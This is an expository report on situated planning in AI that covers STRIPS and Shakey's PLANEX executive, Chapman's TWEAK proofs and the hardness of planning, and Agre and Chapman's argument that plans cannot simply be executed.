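# Situated Planning: Why Plans Need Revising as an Agent Acts

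## What is a plan, and what did classical planners assume about the world?

Situated planning is a loose label in artificial intelligence and robotics for the view that an agent should keep adapting its actions to its circumstances and revise its plans as needed. The view took shape in the 1980s, when the computer scientists David Chapman and Philip Agre and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman attacked the field's standard account of intelligent action. In that account, a program first works out a complete sequence of actions from a description of the world, and a robot then carries it out. Agre and Chapman wrote of "situated activity", and the planning label came later.

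In this report, a plan is a representation of a course of action that an agent makes before acting. A recipe is a plan, and so is a set of directions to the station. A planner is a program that makes plans. Classical planning is the problem of finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, assuming that the planner has a complete and correct model of the world and that only the agent changes anything in it.

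### An errand in STRIPS form

Most classical planners describe actions in a form that goes back to STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), which Fikes and Nilsson (1971) introduced. The institute intended it for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes around a set of rooms.

In STRIPS a state is a list of facts that hold at one moment: the robot is in the office, the door is open. A goal is a fact, or several, that should hold at the end. An action comes with preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and with effects, which STRIPS splits into a delete list (facts that stop being true) and an add list (facts that become true). Working out what an action does is then bookkeeping:

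new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list

Any fact on neither list carries over unchanged. This convention was the program's answer to the frame problem, the need to spell out everything an action leaves alone. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) point out in *STRIPS*, the technical note that preceded the published paper, that an earlier theorem-proving system needed a special axiom to establish that boxes stay put when the robot drives off.

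A robot and a grey box are in an office, a red box is in the store next door, and the door between the rooms is open. The goal is to have the red box beside the grey one. The steps to reach it are the last four of a six-step example in Fikes (1971), *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*. This version uses more readable names and omits facts that never change, such as which rooms the door connects.

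| Step | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go into the store | robot in office; door open | robot in office | robot in store |
| 2. Go to the red box | robot in store; red box in store | robot beside anything else | robot beside red box |
| 3. Push the red box into the office | robot in store; robot beside red box; door open | robot in store; red box in store | robot in office; red box in office; robot beside red box |
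| 4. Push the red box against the grey box | robot beside red box; both boxes in office | red box beside anything else | red box beside grey box |

STRIPS finds such a sequence by working largely backwards. It looks for an action with the unmet goal on its add list, and finds step 4. Step 4 requires the red box to be in the office, which step 3 can achieve. Step 3 requires the robot to be in the store and beside the box, which leads to steps 1 and 2, and the preconditions of step 1 already hold. The search is hard in general, and Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, proved theorems about when a planner can do it correctly. Checking a finished sequence is easy, because anyone can update the facts step by step from the start state and see that the goal holds after step 4.

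### What the guarantee rests on

That check is a kind of proof, and it is the great attraction of classical planning. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) write in their textbook, *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, that if the model were perfect, the plan would be certain to produce the state that the bookkeeping predicts, but that a perfect model is very unlikely. Nau (2025), in the book's lecture slides, *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, lists the requirements for a perfect model, which include a static world with one actor, full observability, no uncertainty about what actions do, no outside events and no explicit time. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), who worked on Shakey, recognized similar limits in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*. They suggested that people might one day call the plans in their own work "simple", because a single robot followed a linear sequence towards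 a single goal in a static environment.

The errand shows why each assumption matters, starting with full knowledge of the initial state. STRIPS plans from its list of facts, and its search never checks that list against the building. If the red box is actually in a third room, the four steps are still a valid plan according to the list, but the robot drives into the store and finds no box.

The assumption that actions have certain effects is just as fragile. In the model, step 3 always puts the red box in the office, but a real box can catch on the door frame and slide off the push bar. Fikes expected such trouble from operations that fail to do what they should, inaccurate sensor data, and mechanical tolerances that let small errors build up.

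Other people in the building can change things while the robot carries out its plan. Someone might shut the door while the robot is in the store, which makes step 3 impossible, or set the red box against the grey one, which makes the errand pointless. Nau's slides list both kinds of event, those that make an action inapplicable and those that make it unnecessary. Unnecessary actions are easy to overlook because nothing visibly fails, but the robot wastes time or, worse, undoes what the other person did.

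Classical planners also assume that actions take no time. The model goes directly from "robot in office" to "robot in store", so it cannot represent a door that swings shut when the robot is halfway through. In Nau's example of a service robot, moving to another room is one line of the plan, but opening a door on the way means identifying the type of door, moving close to the knob, grasping it, turning it and pulling, all while monitoring the result. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) complained that precondition-and-effect models are often too abstract to be much use to the part of a system that has to act.

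Planning also takes time. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) reports that STRIPS, running on SRI's PDP-10 computer, needed about two minutes to find one four-step plan and more than twelve to find a seven-step plan. The proof applied only if the rooms stayed the same during that time.

Nau considers a wrong assumption tolerable if the errors are infrequent and their consequences mild. That seems right, but the proof covers only the model. Whether the result holds in a real building depends on how often people there shut doors and how serious the consequences of an error are.

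### Carrying out a plan

The executive is the part of a system that carries out a plan. The simplest executive for the errand would send the robot four commands in order without ever consulting a sensor, which engineers call running open loop. If the box slips off the push bar in step 3, an open-loop robot goes on to step 4 and pushes at empty air. A closed-loop robot chooses each action based on what its sensors report, so losing the box changes what it does next.

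Execution monitoring lies between the extremes. The executive keeps the plan but checks, as it goes, that the conditions the plan relies on still hold, such as the door being open or the robot being beside the red box. When a check fails, the executive must respond, perhaps by repeating a step or calling the planner for a new plan.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. For the errand, it might start like this: if the boxes are together, stop; if the robot is beside the red box in the office, push it towards the grey one; if the robot is beside the red box in the store and the door is open, push it through. A complete policy must also cover the shut door, the red box in a third room, and every other state the world could get into. The four-step plan is far shorter because it leaves all of those out.

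### How Shakey's executive worked

Shakey, an early robot that SRI worked on from 1966 to 1972, did not execute its plans blindly. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a later collection of the project's reports, describes a motorised vehicle with a television camera, a range-finder and "cat-whisker" touch sensors, which a computer controlled by radio. STRIPS made the plans, and a separate program called PLANEX carried them out. PLANEX's designers thought hard about what it should do when the world did not match the plan.

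PLANEX stored each plan as a triangle table, which records what every step needs and where that need comes from. For the errand it looks like this:

| | From the start | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 | From step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 needs | robot in office; door open | | | | |
| Step 2 needs | red box in store | robot in store | | | |
| Step 3 needs | door open | robot in store | robot beside red box | | |
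| Step 4 needs | grey box in office | | | red box in office; robot beside red box | |
| Goal needs | | | | | red box beside grey box |

Suppose the robot is about to take step 3. For the rest of the plan to work, everything that steps 3 and 4 and the goal need must already be true, except what those two steps will bring about themselves. In the table, these conditions are the entries in the block of cells from the row for step 3 downwards and from the column for step 2 leftwards: door open, robot in store, robot beside red box, grey box in office. The SRI group called this block a kernel. Each step has one, and so does the goal, whose kernel is the bottom row. If a step's kernel holds and the actions have the effects given in their descriptions, running the plan from that step to the end will reach the goal.

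Before every action, PLANEX checks the kernels in order, from the goal's back to step 1's, until it finds one that holds. If it is the goal's kernel, PLANEX stops. If it is a step's kernel, PLANEX takes that step and then searches again from the goal. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS.

If everything goes as expected, this runs the steps in order. It also handles the following cases without special code. If the red box slides off the push bar during step 3 and the robot loses contact with it inside the store, the kernel for step 3 fails because the robot is no longer beside the box. The kernel for step 2 holds, so the robot goes back to the box and tries again. If the robot is already in the store when the errand begins, the kernel for step 2 holds immediately and the robot skips step 1. If a helper has already put the boxes together, the search ends at the goal and the robot stays where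 it is.

With the shut door, a single failed check rules out steps 1, 2 and 3, because "door open" appears in all three kernels. The search order uses such overlaps to reduce the work done by the slow theorem prover. If the robot is in the store with the red box, the kernel for step 4 fails too, and PLANEX has to replan. It keeps the old plan and gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, because a short detour might bring the robot back to a point where it can resume that plan. In Fikes's example, the robot goes through two other doors and a third room to reach the box, pushes it back the same way, and then takes the last step of the original plan.

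The 1972 version could sometimes avoid even that. It replaced the rooms and doors in a plan with variables wherever the plan's logic allowed, so that PLANEX could fill them in during execution. Fikes and colleagues report a run in which Shakey was crossing one room to reach another when a box blocked the door. PLANEX reused the same plan with Shakey's current room as the starting point, and sent the robot through a fourth room without calling STRIPS.

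The scheme has lasted, and the textbook by Ghallab and colleagues includes a procedure, Reactive-Execution, that does nearly the same job. It simulates the last step of the plan from the current state, then the last two, and so on, until it finds a tail that reaches the goal.

### What PLANEX could not do

PLANEX tested its kernels against the robot's stored model, not against the rooms themselves. If someone took the grey box away while Shakey was in the store, "grey box in office" stayed in the model until some routine happened to look. PLANEX also checked only between actions, so during a push Shakey depended on the pushing routine to handle any problems. Nilsson describes these routines as packages with their own perception and error correction built in, so a fair amount of Shakey's ability to recover came from the routines rather than the plan.

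PLANEX also could not detect that an action was misdescribed. If the red box is too heavy to move, step 3 fails and nothing changes. The kernel for step 3 still holds, so PLANEX orders the same push again. The published search procedure does not count the attempts. Fikes and colleagues wrote that when an action consistently fails to have an effect its description lists, the system ought to drop the effect, tighten the preconditions or repair the routine, but they had no algorithm for doing so.

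PLANEX also did not look for a better plan than the one it was executing. If another red box turned up that was nearer and would do as well, the kernels would still hold and the robot would continue with its original plan. Making a whole new plan after every step would catch such opportunities, and the SRI group considered it, but STRIPS took minutes to produce each plan, so they dismissed the idea as "too costly".

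To make the rooms easier for Shakey, the SRI group also painted the boxes in plain colours, chose floor tiles without visible markings and arranged the lighting so that there were hardly any shadows. Shakey's errands succeeded through some mixture of the plan, the executive, the routines underneath and these simplified rooms, so it is hard to say how much credit the plan deserves. Nilsson returned to this work in the 1980s, and *Triangle Tables* (Nilsson, 1985) proposed the executive's data structure as the basis of a general language for programming robots. By then Agre, Chapman and Suchman were raising a more radical doubt, about whether carrying out a plan is even the right description of sensible behaviour. Both Nilsson's work and this doubt raise the question of how much of acting well depends on the plan and how much on what happens after it is made.

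## What did Chapman prove about planning, and what do the proofs leave open?

As a master's student at MIT, David Chapman wanted a planner only as one component of a learning program, so he set out to copy NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti had built in 1975. After four readings and three misconceived versions, he had a planner that worked, but he didn't know why. To find out, he reduced the method to a program called TWEAK, simple enough to prove theorems about. He published the results in an MIT report in 1985 and a journal article in 1987. They show that a planner can be provably correct, but that planning is very hard in general. The hardness results matter to the argument over situated planning because if making plans takes hopelessly long, sensible agents must be doing something else.

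### Two goals that get in each other's way

The errand with the red box had a single goal, but Chapman studied conjunctive goals, in which several facts must all hold at the end. A small puzzle, the Sussman anomaly, shows why they are awkward. Blocks a and b stand on the table, and block c sits on a. The goal is to have a on b and b on c. The robot can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

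Suppose a planner takes the goals one at a time. If it starts by putting b on c, a is at the bottom of a pile of three. If it starts by taking c off a and putting a on b, b is covered and cannot go onto c. Either way, the robot must undo the first goal it achieved to achieve the second.

The best plan is to put c on the table, then b on c, then a on b. The first and third moves serve one goal and the second serves the other, so a planner that finishes one goal before starting the next will never find this plan. Gerald Sussman's 1973 program HACKER had this problem. It built plans like software, with a subroutine for each goal, and never moved a step from one subroutine into another. Sussman got the right answer only by using what he called a "hack".

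### How TWEAK solves it

TWEAK took from NOAH the idea that a plan under construction need not fix the order of its steps. The plan can also leave objects unspecified, as in "put b on something". An incomplete plan represents every fully specified plan that could result from it, and Chapman calls these its completions. A fact is necessarily true if it holds in every completion, and possibly true if it holds in at least one.

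On the anomaly, TWEAK proceeds like this:

1. It adds a step for each goal, "put a on b" and "put b on c", with no order between them.
2. "Put b on c" needs b to be clear. That is true at the start, but "put a on b" might come first and cover b. TWEAK therefore orders "put b on c" before "put a on b".
3. "Put a on b" needs a to be clear, and c is sitting on it. No step in the plan clears a, so TWEAK adds "put c on the table" and places it before "put a on b".
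4. "Put c on the table" needs c to be clear. Again that is true at the start, but "put b on c" might come first. TWEAK orders "put c on the table" before "put b on c".

Only one order now remains, the three-move solution. Chapman's walkthrough assumes that TWEAK makes the right choice each time. In practice, TWEAK has to try alternatives, using a breadth-first search that he thought "certainly too expensive for general use".

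### The modal truth criterion

Each of those moves depended on knowing whether a fact holds at some point in the plan, however the open choices turn out. Going through the completions one by one is hopeless, since ten unordered steps alone have 3,628,800 possible orders. Chapman's central result, the modal truth criterion, gives the answer without listing them. A fact p is necessarily true at a point s in the plan if and only if both of these conditions hold:

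- There is a point t, either s itself or one that always comes before it, at which the initial state or a step always makes p true. This is the establisher.
- Take any step C that might come before s and might make p false. Some other step W always falls between C and s, and makes p true again whenever C has made it false. W is a white knight, and a threatening step that has no white knight is a clobberer.

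In symbols, □ means "in every completion", ≺ means "comes before" and ≈ means "is the same fact as":

∃t ( □(t ≼ s) ∧ □asserted(p, t) )

∧ ∀C ∀q ( □(s ≺ C) ∨ □¬denies(C, q) ∨ □(q ≉ p) ∨ ∃W ∃r ( □(C ≺ W) ∧ □(W ≺ s) ∧ □asserts(W, r) ∧ □(q ≈ p → r ≈ p) ) )

The second line lists four ways in which C can be harmless: C comes after s, C does not deny q, q is a different fact from p, or a white knight follows. The formula includes q and r because a step may mention an object that the planner has not chosen yet, so it is not yet known whether the step affects p.

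The criterion fails without white knights. Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, give an example from Mark Drummond that works like two visitors and a lamp. Each visitor switches the lamp off and later switches it on again, and their actions can interleave in any order. The lamp is always on at the end, because the last action is always to switch it on. But neither visitor's "on" guarantees this by itself, since the other's "off" might come after it.

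Checking the criterion involves combinations of establisher, threat and white knight, and the number of combinations grows only as the cube of the number of steps. TWEAK also uses the criterion to repair plans. To make a fact true, it finds or adds an establisher, then deals with each clobberer by moving it later, choosing objects so that the two facts differ, or using a white knight. Since the criterion covers every way a fact can be necessarily true, no other repairs exist for actions of this kind. Chapman reviewed earlier planners, from HACKER onwards, and concluded that they all used some selection of these repairs, mostly without their builders realising it.

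### A planner that is correct but may never stop

Chapman proved that any plan TWEAK returns solves the problem (correctness) and that no solution exists if TWEAK reports failure or runs forever (completeness). Correctness follows from the criterion, because TWEAK returns a plan only when every goal and precondition is necessarily true. Completeness holds because there are finitely many repairs to try at each stage and the breadth-first search eventually reaches every combination.

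TWEAK can run forever. If two facts are both false and each can only be produced by an action that requires the other, it builds longer and longer chains that alternate between them. Chapman proved that no planner can avoid this in general. His proof encodes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as a planning problem. The machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Facts record the machine's internal state, the position of its reading head and the symbol on each square of tape. Each rule becomes an action, and the goal is for the machine to halt. A plan is then a record of the machine's run, so a plan exists exactly when the machine halts. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide for every machine whether it halts, so planning is undecidable too.

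Chapman pointed out that the theorem is weaker than it looks. An endless tape needs an infinite initial state, which everyday planning problems don't have. The proof also shows that the shortest plan can be arbitrarily long, not that it is hard to find, since TWEAK never has to backtrack on the encoded problems. He left open whether planning is still undecidable from a finite initial state. The answer isn't obvious, because actions may introduce new objects without limit.

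Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, settled the question. With an unlimited supply of objects, planning from a finite initial state is still undecidable if actions can make facts false or require facts to be false, and decidable otherwise. With a fixed, finite set of objects and no function symbols (which would let a planner name endless new objects), planning is always decidable because there are only finitely many states. Planning Shakey's errands is therefore decidable.

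A decidable planning problem can still take impossibly long to solve. Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that even with a finite list of facts, finding out whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only a modest amount of memory, but every known method takes exponential time on the worst cases. To prove the memory bound, Bylander checked whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another by trying every state as the midpoint and checking each half the same way. With 100 facts, the shortest plan might have nearly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but the halving goes only about 100 levels deep, with a few states to remember at each level. To prove that the problem is at least as hard as any other in PSPACE, he again encoded a Turing machine, this time one with limited tape.

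| Kind of planning problem | How hard it is to tell whether a plan exists | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of facts; actions only make facts true, and never require one to be false | Easy (polynomial time) | Bylander |
| The same, but actions may require facts to be false | NP-complete: a plan is easy to check, but no known method is fast in every case | Bylander |
| Fixed list of facts, no restrictions | PSPACE-complete | Bylander |
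| Finitely many objects, action descriptions with variables | EXPSPACE-complete: even the memory may grow exponentially | Erol and colleagues |
| Unlimited objects, finite start, no restrictions | Undecidable | Erol and colleagues |

Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recount in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that planning is PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions and one effect, and that its exact difficulty with one precondition and one effect is still unknown. Some familiar planning problems are easy. A robot can solve any blocks problem by putting every block on the table and then building the piles from the bottom up. This gives the shortest plan for the Sussman anomaly, but finding the shortest plan for blocks problems is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

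### When effects depend on circumstances

All of TWEAK's guarantees depend on actions being simple and always having the same effects. Chapman thought this limit so severe that he called TWEAK "almost useless as a real-world planner". For example, suppose block d has room for two others, and a plan contains three unordered steps that each need a free space on d and put a block there. No step fills d by itself, so no step counts as a clobberer under the criterion, but any two of them together fill d and block the third.

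Chapman's intractability theorem shows that once effects can depend on the situation, checking whether a fact is necessarily true in a partially ordered plan is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The proof builds a plan that tests whether a logical formula is true for all values of its true-or-false variables. Each variable has a step that makes it true, and that step can fall either before or after a marker. The variables whose steps come before the marker count as true and the rest as false, so the possible orders cover every combination of values. After the marker, conditional steps test the formula and, if it holds, make a fact called "satisfied" true. In some orders a variable changes during the test, and a further device makes "satisfied" true in those as well. At the end, "satisfied" is necessarily true exactly when the formula holds for every combination,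 and no known method can decide that quickly in every case.

Chapman saw three possible responses. One was to hope that the cases that come up in practice are easy. His intuition was that they are not, but he considered this an empirical question. Another was to give up guaranteed correctness and sometimes produce plans that do not quite work. The third was to give up generality and use special criteria for structures that turn up in many domains. He worked out one for resources such as space, fuel or money. Under this criterion, the amount left at a later point is at least the amount at an earlier one, minus everything that might be used in between, plus everything that will certainly be added.

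### What the critics corrected

Chapman proved his criterion for necessary truth and stated that the criterion for possible truth is the same with "necessary" and "possible" swapped. The claim about possible truth is wrong. In *On the Complexity of Possible Truth*, Nau proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether some completion of a plan can run and make a given fact true, so Chapman's polynomial-time check for possible truth cannot be correct unless P = NP.

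Kambhampati and Nau give a counterexample. Block A starts on the table, and a plan has two unordered steps, "put A on B" and "take A off B and put it on the table". By the swapped criterion, A might end up on B, since the robot could take A off first and then put it on. But the robot cannot take A off B while A is on the table, so the only order it can carry out leaves A on the table.

This problem doesn't affect necessary truth, because if each precondition holds in every order, then every order can run. It arises with possible truth because each precondition may hold in some order even if no single order satisfies them all. TWEAK's proof of correctness uses only necessary truth, so it still stands.

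They also corrected a more important misreading. Many researchers, Chapman included, took the intractability theorem to mean that planners with partially ordered plans would not cope with richer actions. But a planner does not have to check every order, because the robot will carry out only one. It can pick a single order, simulate it quickly, and stop if that order reaches the goal. UCPOP, a planner built along these lines, handles conditional effects with modest work on each candidate plan. Erol and colleagues found that conditional effects do not change how hard it is to tell whether a plan exists. Planning is still hard because the number of candidate plans can be enormous, but the theorem does not show that richer actions are a special obstacle.

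### Does worst-case hardness mean that agents do not plan?

Bylander argues that intractable theories cannot explain intelligence because no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. But he makes a large exception for methods that solve most cases efficiently. A proof of PSPACE-completeness shows that any fast method will fail on some problems, assuming, as nearly everyone does, that some PSPACE problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. It does not show how often such problems come up.

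Planning competitions can test whether methods of that kind exist. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) collected 29 planners from competitions between 1998 and 2023 and ran them on modern machines, with 30 minutes for each problem. The problems came from 42 domains, with sizes adjusted to challenge current planners. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 problems. FF, from 2000, solved 537, LAMA, from 2011, solved 781, and Levitron, from 2023, solved 953. All the planners ran on the same hardware, so faster computers cannot explain the difference.

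Much of the improvement came from heuristic search, in which a planner estimates how far each state is from the goal and explores the most promising states first. FF computes its estimate as if actions never made anything false, which brings the problem close to the easy case in the first row of the table. In the Sussman anomaly, which HACKER could not solve without a workaround, the robot has three possible first moves. The simplified problem needs two more steps after "put c on the table", but three after "put b on c" or "put c on b". The estimate is therefore lowest after the right first move.

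Finding the shortest plan is still much harder. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023 International Planning Competition* that, in the section for planners that guarantee a shortest plan, the winner solved 77 problems and a blind search, which doesn't estimate the distance to the goal, solved 50. Twelve of the 22 entrants did no better than the blind search, partly because half of them supported conditional effects poorly or not at all.

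On the evidence so far, Chapman's first way out has worked better than he expected, at least for planners that accept any plan that reaches the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that even frontier language models are now competitive. But people wrote these test domains, and Taitler and colleagues warn that the domains do not represent all possible tasks. Performance is also uneven. In one domain, a planner from 2000 solves all 30 problems, while hardly any other planner solves more than 20. And every competitor starts with a complete and correct model, which a robot in a real building does not have.

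Worst-case hardness is also a poor reason to prefer improvising to planning. Bylander notes that his results apply to both deliberative and reactive planners. The difficulty lies in reaching the goal whenever it is reachable, so an agent that did this reliably without plans would be solving the same hard problem. An improvising agent can be fast because it sometimes fails, but a planner can also accept some failures in exchange for speed. Worst-case hardness does give good reason to doubt any general method claimed to succeed every time.

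### Chapman's doubts about his own subject

Chapman ended his report by asking whether people plan like this at all. Since the Turing machine encoding showed that any computation can be recast as a planning problem, it seemed to him that planning was too broad a notion to study. He proposed the slogan "'planning' means 'computation'" and thought it made no more sense to talk about "the planning problem" than about "the computation problem".

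Chapman also worried about unexpected events. Some systems of the time responded to them by calling their planner again. He thought this inadequate in "the real world, which has tigers in it", because an agent that meets a tiger needs to have prepared for it.

Chapman guessed that people mostly improvise by doing something easy and fixing the result when it goes wrong. He noted that Sussman's HACKER had worked that way, although the bugs it could fix were ones that TWEAK never makes. None of his theorems supports this guess, which is about what people actually do, and he described his evidence as anecdotal. He cited *Plans and Situated Actions*, a report that Lucy Suchman had just written at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, as evidence. He pointed to *Routines*, a 1985 memo by Philip Agre, for the beginnings of research on improvisation.

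## Why can a plan not simply be executed?

Chapman's doubts about planning became a joint argument with Agre in two position papers for an October 1987 workshop in Santa Cruz. Their MIT memo *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988, revised 1989) developed those papers into four objections to what they called the plan-as-program view.

On this view, a plan is a kind of computer program, made up of basic commands such as PUT-ON(x, y) and instructions about their order. The executive runs the plan as a computer runs code. It has no information about blocks or rooms beyond what the plan contains. It interprets its sensors only to test conditions that appear in the plan, and it never swaps, adds or reorders steps. If it gets into trouble, it hands control back to the planner. Agre and Chapman wrote that "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb". The view concerns how an agent uses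 a plan, so the planner may make the plan by any method, including proof, rule of thumb or adapting an old one.

Shakey's executive, PLANEX, fits this description only in part. It could skip or repeat steps and make some substitutions. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that has to push a certain box under a window and climb on it to close the window. When the robot finds another box already there, PLANEX uses that one and continues. But PLANEX followed the same fixed procedure for every task, and it would have used a box too flimsy to stand on unless someone had written sturdiness into the preconditions for climbing.

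### Where the word "execution" came from

Agre and Chapman suspected that the word "execution" made the view of plans as programs attractive. People execute orders and wills, usually to the letter, so the word suggests that carrying out a plan leaves nothing to decide. They preferred to speak of "using" a plan. They traced AI's use of "execution" to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram.

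The book, published in 1960, was a reply to behaviourism, which explained behaviour as chains of responses to stimuli. Karl Lashley had argued in 1951 that such chains could not account for fluent speech, and that some central process in the brain must settle the order of the words beforehand. Agre (1997), in *Planning and improvisation*, traces the computational idea of a plan back to this argument. Other critics of behaviourism held that even a rat builds a mental map of its surroundings. The book's opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, quotes Edwin Guthrie's complaint that this theory left the rat "buried in thought", since a map alone does not make a rat move. Miller, Galanter and Pribram proposed the Plan to connect knowing with acting.

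Agre's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), examines how Miller, Galanter and Pribram defined a Plan in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). They defined it as a hierarchical process that can control the order in which an organism performs a sequence of operations, and said that a creature executes a Plan when that Plan is in control. They were fairly confident that a Plan was "essentially the same as a program for a computer", but shortly afterwards they also used the word for a rough sketch of a course of action. Their opening chapter is about sketchy plans. In it, someone brushing their teeth decides to answer a pile of letters after lunch, and works out what to write and where to find a stamp when the time comes.

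Agre thought this ambiguity did lasting damage. In his panel statement in *Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990), he separated two accounts that the book runs together. If an agent takes a whole plan from a store and executes it, the plan explains the structure of its behaviour, but the agent is almost entirely inflexible. If the agent assembles its plan bit by bit as it acts, it can adapt, but the plan no longer explains that structure. Agre allowed that some complex combination might reconcile the two. The example of the letters suggests a fairly simple one, in which the sketch explains why the letters come after lunch and circumstances explain the rest.

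Another of Agre's complaints seems to me harder to answer. In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre (1997) points out that Miller, Galanter and Pribram found a Plan behind anything orderly or purposeful that people do. With a term that broad, it is hard to see what behaviour could count against the theory. He also notes that they had no detailed theory of how people make new Plans. AI researchers then worked hard on making plans and treated execution as little more than running a program, so the dumb executive owes more to AI than to Miller, Galanter and Pribram. The word "execution" cannot have influenced researchers quite as much as Agre and Chapman suspected, since the SRI group used it and still built an executive that checked its plan before every action.

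### The cost of making the plan

If plans are programs, then planning is automatic programming. Agre and Chapman first object that this is intractable, relying on Chapman's theorems, which concern worst cases.

Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the Santa Cruz session on planning and execution, gave the most useful reply. McDermott (1991), in *Robot Planning*, agreed that classical planning had turned out to be intractable, but added that "a little bit of it pays off". A robot with a map can work out a useful route with little computation. Planners can also store past plans and adapt them. *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning*, Swartout's collection of session summaries, describes a debate about this method. The participants agreed that a traditional planner could produce the same plans, given enough time. Advocates of stored plans maintained that their method was usually faster and made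 fewer mistakes, but the two sides could not settle the matter because they did not agree on what the basic terms meant.

Agre's thesis explains why planners tried to guarantee their plans. If the executive cannot use any judgment, the plan has to work whatever happens. By contrast, someone giving directions to a sensible adult can leave things to chance. Much of the intractability therefore comes from combining guaranteed plans with a dumb executive, and dropping either one makes planning easier.

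### The closed door and the pen on the desk

Agre and Chapman next object that the world changes in ways the planner cannot predict. If the planner foresees a particular uncertainty, and the executive can detect how it turns out, the plan can include a branch for each case. Otherwise the agent needs a new plan, and something has to detect that need.

Suppose you are about to walk through the kitchen door to fetch a pen. Finding the door closed would be a contingency, an unexpected problem, while finding a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen would be an opportunity, an unexpected benefit. An executive that checks preconditions will detect the closed door, because walking through a door requires it to be open, but it will miss the pen on the desk. No check fails, because every remaining step of the plan is still possible, the pen in the kitchen is still there, and you do not yet have a pen,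 so you walk past the desk.

Precondition checks also miss some contingencies, because preconditions specify only when an action is possible, and many possible actions are bad ideas. In Agre and Chapman's example, putting your pants on over your shoes may violate no precondition but is usually not sensible.

A designer could keep adding conditions, but Agre doubted that the list would ever end. He once climbed two flights of stairs to see a colleague, found her on the phone, and went to the bathroom across the hall instead of waiting. An executive could have a rule to give up a visit if the person is on the phone. But in an emergency you would interrupt, unless the call was about a bigger emergency. Agre struggled to think of a condition that could never justify abandoning a plan. He concluded that an executive should be about as smart as its planner, which removes the reason for separating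 them.

McDermott's examples at the workshop show how much a robot can miss. He imagined a robot with orders to cut a road so that the enemy cannot use it. It plans to drive some way down the road and lay mines, but finds that a bridge on the way is gone. An executive that repairs the plan looks for another way across the river, although the missing bridge already stops the enemy from using the road. Another robot, on its way to attack vehicles in a distant area, drives past an enemy vehicle because it plans to start looking only when it arrives. McDermott thought the robot should continuously check large amounts of sensor data against all its goals, but he did not expect sensors to be good enough for that in the foreseeable future.

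McDermott (1992), in *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, studied plans that handle contingencies by including steps for sensing the world and responding to the results. The agent starts with a default plan of this kind, so it can react at once while a planner tries to improve the plan. Such a plan can respond to a wide range of events, provided that its designer or planner thought of them. When something else happened, the usual answer was to call the planner again, which Agre and Chapman considered a poor substitute for paying attention all along.

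Improvising also has limits, since it depends on being able to recover from mistakes. The workshop report gives medicine and military operations as cases where it is reckless to go ahead and hope to repair the damage later, even though nobody knows the exact state of the world. Agre was impressed by how rarely this matters in daily life. He listed twenty things hardly ever worth anticipating, including the number of pennies in your pocket and which side of a refrigerator door the handle is on. He also suspected that people overestimate trouble because they remember it, as when they recall the one breakfast in a thousand that they spilled in their lap. His evidence comes largely from his own days in kitchens and offices, which people have arranged so that mistakes do little harm. He accepted that planning ahead can avoid trouble but means deciding with less information. The right balance presumably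 differs between a kitchen and an operating theatre.

### How much a plan has to spell out

Agre and Chapman's objection about detail starts from the view, accepted by most planning researchers, that no system can plan a realistic activity down to the last movement. The executive has to fill in some of the details, and the planner needs to know which ones it can leave out. A dumb executive needs every detail specified, while a smarter one can work from a broad outline and has the advantage of basing its decisions on what actually happens.

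Planning researchers responded by building plans from smaller plans. *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* describes NOAH, the planner that Chapman had tried to copy. NOAH starts with a one-step plan, which amounts to "solve the problem", and expands it into more and more detailed actions. The same idea lets a planner draw on a library of ready-made subplans, each with a contract that specifies the effects it will have if certain preconditions hold. The planner reasons only about the contracts. For the errand with the red box, it uses only the fact that "push the box through the door" works when the door is open and the robot is beside the box. The subplan handles steering and correcting for slips.

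Agre and Chapman had two doubts about this. First, the executive still cannot depart from the plan except by returning control to the planner, so the pen on the desk still goes unnoticed. Second, a subplan is very hard to write because it has to fulfil its contract whatever the circumstances. If the red box is slightly too wide for the door, the contract fails, and the planner has to think about widths after all. They argued that in a complicated setting, so many small facts can affect the order of the big steps that a clean division into levels may not exist.

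Agre's thesis includes a plan for breakfast of the kind he expected an AI planner to produce. It has five stages: assemble the materials, combine them, eat, clean up, and put things away. The milk goes back in the last stage, but a person standing beside the refrigerator might put it back right after pouring it. This saves a trip but moves a step from the last stage to the second, for a reason that appears only when the description includes where the person is standing.

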